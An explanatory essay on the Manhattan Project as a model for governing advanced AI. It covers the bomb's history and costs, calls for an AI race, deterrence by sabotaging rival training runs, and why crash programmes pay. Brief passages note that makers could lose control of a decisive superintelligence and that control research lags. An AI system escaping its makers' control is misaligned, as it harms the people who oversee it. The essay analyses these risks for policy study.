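# The Manhattan Project as a Model for Governing Dangerous AI

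## The wartime bomb project and the claims made by comparing AI to it

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it in secret from 1942, and American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Politicians, AI developers and their critics now compare advanced AI to the bomb, but they recommend conflicting policies. Some want a government to build the most powerful AI before a rival does. Others want to restrict access to the technology, put it under shared international control, or ban it.

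### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Physicists soon understood that the atoms were splitting, a process they named fission. They also realized that each split released energy and more neutrons, which could split other atoms in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the military possibilities. Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee, which achieved little.

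The push for an American bomb project came from Britain, where a government committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of uranium-235. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, recounts that after seeing the British calculations, Washington enlarged the work and gave it to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps names its districts after places, and the project's first headquarters was on Broadway in New York, so it became the Manhattan Engineer District. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942 and kept the name because it revealed nothing about the project.

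Groves had to produce fissile material, meaning material that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, on an industrial scale. The main fissile materials are plutonium and uranium rich in uranium-235. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The remainder is mostly uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant that separates them has to exploit a weight difference of about one per cent. Plutonium, a metal that reactors make from uranium-238, offered another route. Nobody knew which route would succeed in time, so Groves paid for both.

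Three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, each by a different method. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. The uranium bomb could use a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would have blown itself apart too early in such a device, so they invented a second design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium inwards. They tested the plutonium design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, and a plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki three days after that.

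### What it cost and who did the work

The usual figures for the Manhattan Project, a cost of about $2 billion and a peak workforce of about 130,000, are roughly right. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the cost at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Monthly accounts that run to December 1946 add up to $2.19 billion.

| Site or item | Purpose | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
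|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium, also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors | $27 million | 1% |

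Los Alamos, which dominates the films and popular histories, received 4 per cent of the project's money. About 80 per cent went to plants that produced fissile material. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein also attributes Germany's failure to a lack of industrial production, since its physicists were not very far behind in understanding but the country never moved beyond laboratory work.

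The project was also a crash programme, a state effort that spends whatever it takes to reach one technical goal fast. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science for Roosevelt, had guessed it would cost $400 million, but it cost five times that. The early money came from the president's discretionary funds because Bush thought that defending the request before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy.

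Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Many more worked on it over time, because workers often quit, fell ill or lost their jobs. The contractors building Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced about 17 per cent of workers each month, a rate that roughly reproduces the known total of hires, and estimated that 485,000 people, or about one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The estimate may be somewhat high, because it counts anyone the contractors hired twice as two people.

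### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are language models, programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text in small pieces called tokens. Their behaviour depends on their weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training.

In the main stage of training, the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then compares this prediction with the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one hundredth. The software calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of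 tokens. Later rounds of training, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, turn this text predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions and carry out long tasks.

All this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, which frontier developers get from vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres. They spend so heavily because of a pattern that the policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*: as data, compute and model size grow, the average penalty falls, but each further gain is smaller and costs much more than the last. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute to let it calculate for longer on each question.

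Building, holding and using a model are different activities. Building a model means training it. Holding it means having the file of weights, which lets the holder run and alter the model. Using it means giving it work to do, which most people do through a company's servers without having the file.

Building, holding and using an atomic bomb are closely linked. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, only one party can hold it at a time, and using it destroys it. An AI developer pays for training once, after which a copy of the weights costs almost nothing and a million people can use the same model at once. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and permanently lose control of these open-weight models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Sastry and colleagues' observation that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear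 parallel. A rule on who may build a model therefore does not determine who may hold or use it.

### Four claims under one name

Calls for a "new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and multiplied after it. Wellerstein's FAS essay notes that by 2013 people wanted one for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements, and most of them meant little more than a big government investment. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) calls the nuclear comparison ubiquitous in debates on AI. In those debates, people use the name to make at least four separate claims.

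The boldest claim is that a state should race to build advanced AI. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, made this the first of its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission also wanted long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon "DX rating" for AI supplies. The rating would put the government first in the queue for chips, transformers and anything else the project needed, but would not let it seize private property.

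The plan consisted only of those few lines. In Hyperdimensional, Ball pointed out that the terms "Manhattan Project" and "AGI" seemed to appear nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and he suspected the proposal was a trial balloon. The commissioners did not explain who would lead the work, whether the companies would merge, or whether their many foreign employees could stay. A year later, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft.

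Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the same theme on 28 February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge. According to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, he said it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race." Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, joined him at the news conference, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). Wright announced a policy of promoting nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. In this version of the project, the state helps supply electricity for models that companies build.

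Others hold that the work should be state-run and secret. The nearest official step in that direction is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy, which grew out of the wartime project, to operate a single platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Outside partners must pass vetting and comply with classification and export rules.

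The resemblance does not go much further. Trump made the mission dependent on money Congress appropriates and opened it to companies and universities, with provisions for commercial rights and even foreign collaboration. The mission aims to apply AI to at least 20 scientific problems at first, including fusion and semiconductors. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects.

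Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, and that its head, Darío Gil, disputes accounts that his office is diverting research funds to it. Groves seldom had to answer questions about funding because almost no one in Congress knew what the money was for.

Li (2025) pointed out this difference early, arguing in *America's Genesis Mission* that the wartime project succeeded by concentrating resources on a single breakthrough, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power across many fields. Li works at a Chinese state-linked institute and has reason to play down an American programme directed at China, but the 297 projects support this argument.

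A third group cites nuclear history to argue that others should be kept from getting dangerous AI. Their model is the decades after 1945 rather than the wartime project. Hatz describes two examples. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and limit outside states' access to essential inputs. A 2025 strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips and model weights. Both proposals are forms of non-proliferation, policy meant to stop more states or groups from getting a weapon.

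Another claim is that a comparable effort should go into making AI safe. Recent proposals come close to this but do not ask for a crash programme. In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for the United States on the way to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. According to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND wants the government to spend now to keep its options open, with AI safety among the first investments. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) calls on a federal task force, which is due to recommend what role the government should take in advanced AI, to prepare for the failure of other precautions.

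Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. For example, a government could race in the open with private companies, or it could pay for safety research on the wartime scale without building a model of its own.

### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, set out to map what scholars had learned from the nuclear case. She searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth, and works that recommended nothing for AI. Forty-three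 remained, and she sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, above all the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of the first plans for international control
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as the favourite model
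- safety regulation within one country, drawing on the rules for nuclear power stations

Critics of the comparison cite many differences: AI is a general-purpose technology, it exists as software, private firms lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences, but her central finding is that most of the ways researchers use the comparison do not depend on close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the doctrine of mutual assured destruction to ask whether the threat of sabotage could deter a state from rushing to build superintelligence. They look for warnings, which can usefully include nuclear policies that would fail for AI because the two technologies differ. They also recover bold ideas, such as handing the bomb to an international authority, which statesmen seriously discussed in the 1940s.

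Hatz's method of choosing her sample limits what her finding shows. People who write a paper to draw lessons from nuclear history will generally find some, and her search would have excluded a critic who dismissed the analogy in a page or two. The 43 works show that researchers can use the comparison, but not that any given lesson is sound. Soundness matters most for those who want to copy a nuclear policy outright, because that use does require the two cases to be alike.

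### A test for the analogy

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) makes the comparison more exact by naming five conditions that allowed the wartime project to succeed: the basic physics was already known, the technical goal was sharply defined, exile from Europe had gathered the experts in one country, money was almost unlimited, and the scientists feared a German bomb. Martin and Halina found that AI in 2019 met none of these conditions properly. At least one of their findings is now out of date. They saw no AI project with funding near $30 billion, but several American companies now each spend more than that in a year, largely on data centres and chips. Checking each condition separately is still useful because it shows which findings need revising.

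Means of control can be compared in the same way, by identifying the feature that made a nuclear control work or fail and then checking whether AI has that feature. A difference such as bombs being metal and models being software doesn't show whether a control would work for AI until someone shows that the control depended on that difference.

Controls on fissile material work in large part because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it and the plants that produce it are hard to hide. Advanced chips are partly similar, since training a frontier model requires many of them and few firms can produce them. But Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Someone who steals a trained model's weights also has no need to repeat the training. The comparison therefore applies to some extent to controlling who can build a model, but much less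 to controlling who can possess one.

Identifying which feature of the project produced a given result is the harder half of the test, because there was no second Manhattan Project for comparison. For example, Germany and Japan never grasped what the Americans were doing. Wellerstein's FAS essay attributes their ignorance mostly to their weak spying inside the United States, rather than to American secrecy. If he is right, a government that copied Groves's security rules could not count on the same result against a rival with competent spies.

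## The argument for a government race to build advanced AI first

The fullest case for an American state project came five months before the commission's recommendation. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, a chapter in a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. The argument has four steps:

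1. Superintelligence will be decisive in war. Aschenbrenner expects the entire American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
2. A rival will build it. He expects China to launch a formidable effort of its own, helped by what it steals from American companies.
3. Companies cannot protect it. A start-up cannot hold off a great power's spies, competition tempts it to skimp on safety, and its chief executive answers to no voter.
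4. The state therefore has to take charge.

Aschenbrenner compares this arrangement, which would not require outright nationalisation, to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. Close allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and agreed to use it only by mutual consent. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

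His best argument is that several companies racing one another cannot easily slow down together when a new model shows warning signs. A single project with a clear lead could use some months of that lead to work on safety. He also asks whether anyone would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal. Gibbons shares that worry about AI companies, but notes that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, a power that some members of Congress want to limit. Moving AI into government could also leave the decision with one person.

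Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He argues that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not. He also calls a government project the only sane option, which is a separate claim, because a government's action can be predictable and still be wrong. He admits that he is not confident such a project would be competent.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
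|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Largely borne out, most clearly in mathematics |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Early: the commission proposed one in November 2024 |
| AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027–28 | Early: AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Companies merge, researchers move to a secure site, Congress pays trillions | Late 2026–28 | Has not happened: the companies still compete and raise their own money |
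| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Still open |

His predictions about the technology have been more accurate than his predictions about the government. He expected a political change like that of early 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down the country and spending more than a tenth of GDP. AI has not caused a similar change. His prediction runs to 2028, so it is too soon to call it wrong, but much of the technical progress that he expected to force the government to act has arrived, and the government has mostly encouraged private companies and used their products.

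*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) lists the $500 billion Stargate data-centre scheme among the Trump administration's AI plans. The scheme relies on private investors. According to *Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026), the first public challenges of the Genesis Mission directly concern nuclear weapons. In these challenges, the Department of Energy is treating AI as a tool for weapons work, much as it has long treated supercomputers.

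### A weapon, or an input to weapons

Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers. Governments leave most of that production to private firms and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees almost the whole production chain. If AI resembles electricity, a government can buy it from several suppliers and guard only its own uses of it. Ball made the same comparison in Hyperdimensional after the commission's report appeared, and asked how wise a Manhattan Project for electricity or computers would sound.

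The disagreement is about how much work it takes to put a finished model to military use. If an army also needs secret data, special software and purpose-built hardware, the state can restrict those and leave the model on the open market. But if the model can plan a campaign or design a weapon on request, anyone who has the weights is close to having the weapon. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself reported that GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the tasks in a programming test, while a product with extra software around the model solved 14 to 23 per cent. Models now need much less of that extra software, at least in programming, which weakens the comparison with electricity.

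Even a very useful AI model would fall far short of giving its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner that advantage. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy American cities has not lost.

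*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests how the second might happen. AI might find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile missile launcher, or make a missile shield work. Most of these would need large numbers of sensors or interceptors, which take time to manufacture. A rival would probably see some of that construction and could respond with more missiles or better hiding places. Aschenbrenner's first premise therefore holds only if AI speeds up manufacturing as well as design, or finds a weapon that needs little hardware, such as a cyberattack on the systems that command nuclear forces.

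People who doubt the premise tend to want a different kind of programme. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) rejects the idea of AI as a "wonder weapon" and proposes the Apollo Moon programme as the model. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year at their height, or about $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. Chessen and Martell would spend the money on spreading AI through schools, small firms and hospitals, and on safety and security, energy, and technical approaches that companies neglect. They fear that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as the bomb made people distrust nuclear power even though it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

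They also doubt that America would win a race between state mega-projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. Ball raised the same doubt, citing the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and gather its chips there if it chose to centralise. American companies have an advantage in advanced chips, but a state-run race would depend partly on power stations and construction, where China is strong.

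The Apollo model also has weaknesses. Kennedy gave NASA one goal, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back by the end of the decade, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. Spreading AI through society has no clear point of completion, so the proposal keeps Apollo's openness but leaves out much of what made it a crash programme. It also assumes that AI is not decisive in war. If Aschenbrenner is right that it is, an open programme would help rivals get the technology he wants to keep from them.

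The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison for another reason. In an October 2026 Financial Times column, quoted in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he argued that political economy separates AI from the bomb. The wartime project was government industrial policy run by experts. AI came out of search engines and advertising, and companies paid for it first from their own cash and later through Wall Street. He added that the main actors are now businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, so even their warnings about danger look like attempts to secure a monopoly. Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb in 1942 without moving the stock market. A government that took over AI or slowed it down today would have to deal with investors who have bet on its growth and a wider economy that depends on it. Tooze's argument helps explain why the state has so far left the companies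 in charge, but it does not show that a state project would be a bad idea.

### If the winner takes everything, rivals will try to stop the race

Katzke and Futerman accept the case for racing and ask what follows from it:

1. Suppose that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, including the power to disarm a nuclear rival.
2. Suppose also that states understand this and care most about survival. Without that, nobody would have a motive to race.
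3. A rival that sees America getting close then expects to lose its security for good.
4. Before the system is finished, the rival can still attack the data centres and chip factories, with hackers or with conventional weapons. It may hope to keep the war small.
5. If it judges that risk to be smaller than the risk of waiting, it attacks. The race has then caused the conflict that it was supposed to win.

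They concede that a rival might not try to stop the project if it doesn't realise what superintelligence means, doesn't know about the project, or believes it can win the race itself. But the first possibility contradicts the reasons for racing, secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale, and if the rival believes it can win, America can no longer count on victory.

The wartime project avoided this problem because Germany and Japan did not know what Groves was building. The Soviet Union did know, through its spies, but it was an ally at the time and chose to copy the work. An AI race is not secret, since American officials have announced it and the data centres are visible from space. The objection also points to a conflict in Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a wide lead because a narrow one would leave no time for safety, but a wide lead would persuade a rival that it cannot catch up and has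 to attack.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability that would make it decisive would also make it hardest to control. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in command would hold power at home that courts and elections might not be able to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, more likely to turn into war.

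Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state values four outcomes: *a* if both sides hold back, *b* if it races alone, *c* if both race, and *d* if only the rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma *b* is greater than *a* and *c* is greater than *d*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma *a* is greater than *b*, because winning alone brings the dangers just described, but *c* is still greater than *d*. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

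*p* > (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

If the four outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the state should hold back when it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. If being left behind is catastrophic and is valued at −8 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. Inspections would then have to be more reliable to give the state enough confidence to hold back.

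Aschenbrenner would deny that *a* is greater than *b*, since he thinks a democratic winner could keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weak where it assumes inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, because companies now sell their frontier models to the public and train the next ones on the same kinds of chips. An inspector would have to judge how capable a model will be before its training is finished. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue similarly that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

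Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the same danger and try to turn it into a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could start with covert damage to training runs and escalate to physical strikes on data centres. They believe that this standoff already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. They want states to keep it stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them. Nolan quotes their objection that a Manhattan Project assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

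MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, which deters states from using weapons they already have, but MAIM has to stop a state from finishing a new weapon. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the training run that produces superintelligence may look much like the one before it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

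*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that the threats themselves could lead to a military clash. It also describes how MAIM might decay as developers protect their projects better against hackers and saboteurs. The milder threats would stop working, until only a ballistic missile attack was left. Good security, which Aschenbrenner wants for other reasons, would therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

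Hendrycks and colleagues point to two nuclear precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This record suggests that a rival might well hesitate to strike data centres in a nuclear-armed country. A government that races is betting on that hesitation while telling the rival that its survival is at stake.

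### The fear of a German bomb

Aschenbrenner's second premise, that a rival will build the technology, was also the premise of the Manhattan Project. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the memorandum that started serious British work on an atomic bomb. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes their warning that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they argued that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect against it, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon". This was an argument for having a bomb, whether or not Germany got one first. The case for racing to superintelligence depends on a stronger claim, that the second state to build it could no longer deter the first.

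Germany was not racing to build a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, its leaders decided against a full programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took command. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and labour and raw materials were short. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to figures in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three, so it spent nearly all the money after the race had ended.

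The Allies learned only late in the war how far Germany was from a bomb. In 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the front line to find out what German physicists had done. In Strasbourg in November 1944 they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of getting one soon. In April 1945 the team reached Haigerloch in southern Germany and took apart Heisenberg's last reactor experiment. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. *Did Germany really come close to making an atomic bomb?* (McRae, 2026) reports a recent study suggesting that the German reactor could not have sustained one, because it lacked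 the necessary uranium and heavy water.

*Are you really in a race?* concludes that anyone who wants to race should first find out whether the other side is racing. Its second example is from the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate counted four, while the United States had about 40. The essay concedes that Washington had also underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb to take a decade when it took four years.

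The essay's claim that the German scare brought the bomb forward by perhaps ten years is a guess. Britain had already concluded that a bomb was feasible, and other countries might have built one by the 1950s. The fear was not foolish in 1941, because Germans had discovered fission and underestimating Germany could have lost the Allies the war. The failure came later, when the project had grown and no one had made its continuation depend on what Germany was doing. China clearly has companies that build strong models, but that doesn't show that its leaders are running an all-out state programme for superintelligence, just as Germany's excellent physicists did not amount to a bomb project.

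### Why the work went on

Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that if Germany had no bomb, America would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, reached the same conclusion as Goudsmit and left at the end of 1944. According to Scientific American, he was the only scientist to leave the project once the Nazi threat was over, and the others kept working without pause after Germany surrendered. Rotblat campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

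In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues had given for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, which they wanted to settle before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Senior officials' aims had changed too. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* recalls that President Truman's secretary of state admitted wanting to end the war with Japan before Stalin joined it. Veterans Breakfast Club notes that officials at times stressed the project's continuity with the earliest research because that work, motivated by fear of the Nazis, was easier to defend than the later stages.

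Tallarita published his essay in November 2026 after searching Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for an explanation of why people keep building AI that they think might destroy civilisation. Fear that an enemy would build the bomb was only one of the motives he found. Another was a sense of inevitability. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb, and said 28 years later that he had taken sleeping pills every night since. States also came to see nuclear weapons as a mark of national standing. Some people understood the danger but could not believe in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought this unlikely. Tallarita admits to the same disbelief about AI, which he has worried about since 2015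 without changing how he lives.

Germany's defeat removed only one of the motives for building the bomb, the fear of an enemy, which helps to explain why only one person resigned afterwards. Tallarita infers that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is possible, for some of the same reasons. But his evidence comes from people who did build the bomb, and it leaves out the physicists who refused to join and the countries that later gave up their programmes. It better supports a narrower claim, that proof that China was not racing would probably not be enough to stop an American project once it had a large staff and budget.

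### When a crash programme pays

Even a justified race can start too early. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argued that a crash programme speeds up a technology only once scientists understand the problem well enough to lay out the steps to a solution. Before then, extra money pays for more research, but nobody knows what to build. They called the later period, when a huge effort could speed up development, the "runway". They worried that a state that noticed it had reached the runway might suddenly abandon openness and international cooperation.

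The runway for the bomb began in about 1941. Two billion dollars in 1939 would have achieved far less, partly because Glenn Seaborg's team did not isolate plutonium until early 1941. The American programme also failed for two years to realise that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before most of it had reacted. Ord credits the British with pointing out both this problem and the solution of using fast neutrons.

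The science was not finished when Groves took command of the project. Fermi had not yet achieved a chain reaction, and scientists at Los Alamos learned only in 1944 that the simple bomb design would not work for the plutonium they were getting from reactors. For this reason, Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) warns against treating the project as mere "engineering details". By 1941, though, scientists knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and could name several ways to get it.

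Ord sets out the requirements as a diagram of "ands" and "ors". A bomb needed the basic ideas, major political commitment and a workable design, but any one of several routes to the fissile material would do, so Groves's parallel plants protected the project against the failure of any one route. Three independent routes with an even chance each would give a seven-in-eight chance that at least one worked. But haste also led the project to drop the centrifuge as a way of enriching uranium after early trouble. Small teams later made it about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, using techniques that engineers already had during the war.

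AI meets part of the runway condition, because developers have a working recipe for more capable models and can forecast how far the average prediction penalty will fall as they add compute. In 2024, Ball doubted that a lower penalty would by itself produce flashes of genius, and he expected the next large models to disappoint. The recipe has since produced new results in mathematics, helped by the later stages of training and by letting models calculate for longer. But while the British could calculate that a bomb would need 25 pounds of uranium, no one can calculate how much compute superintelligence requires, and developers find out what a larger model can do by building it.

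If advanced AI is close to being built, private money has brought it to that point. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way. A government would therefore add much less than it did in 1942, when nobody else would have paid for Oak Ridge. It could offer stronger security and faster access to land and power. If it merged the companies, it could also pool their chips, but it would have to choose among their technical approaches, and Ball could find no plan for making that choice. Groves improved his odds of success by keeping rival methods going, and a merged project could easily lower its odds by dropping them.

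Research on controlling the finished system is further behind. Researchers have useful methods for training models to behave and for monitoring them, but no agreed plan for getting from those methods to a superintelligence that people can trust. Aschenbrenner lists this as one of the unsolved problems his project would face in its most frantic year. The builders of the bomb did not have this problem, because a bomb does not make decisions. A crash programme started now would speed up the building of more capable models, since researchers have a fairly clear idea of how to do that, but it could do much less for control until they find a workable approach.

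## Keeping the knowledge secret

The first country to build a dangerous technology keeps its lead only until others learn to build it too. Secrecy can delay them, and a few physicists tried to keep the knowledge behind the atomic bomb secret before any government did.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Spencer Weart, using letters and interviews, found in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, disliked secrecy and suspected Szilard of wanting money. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that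 the patent was not very useful either.

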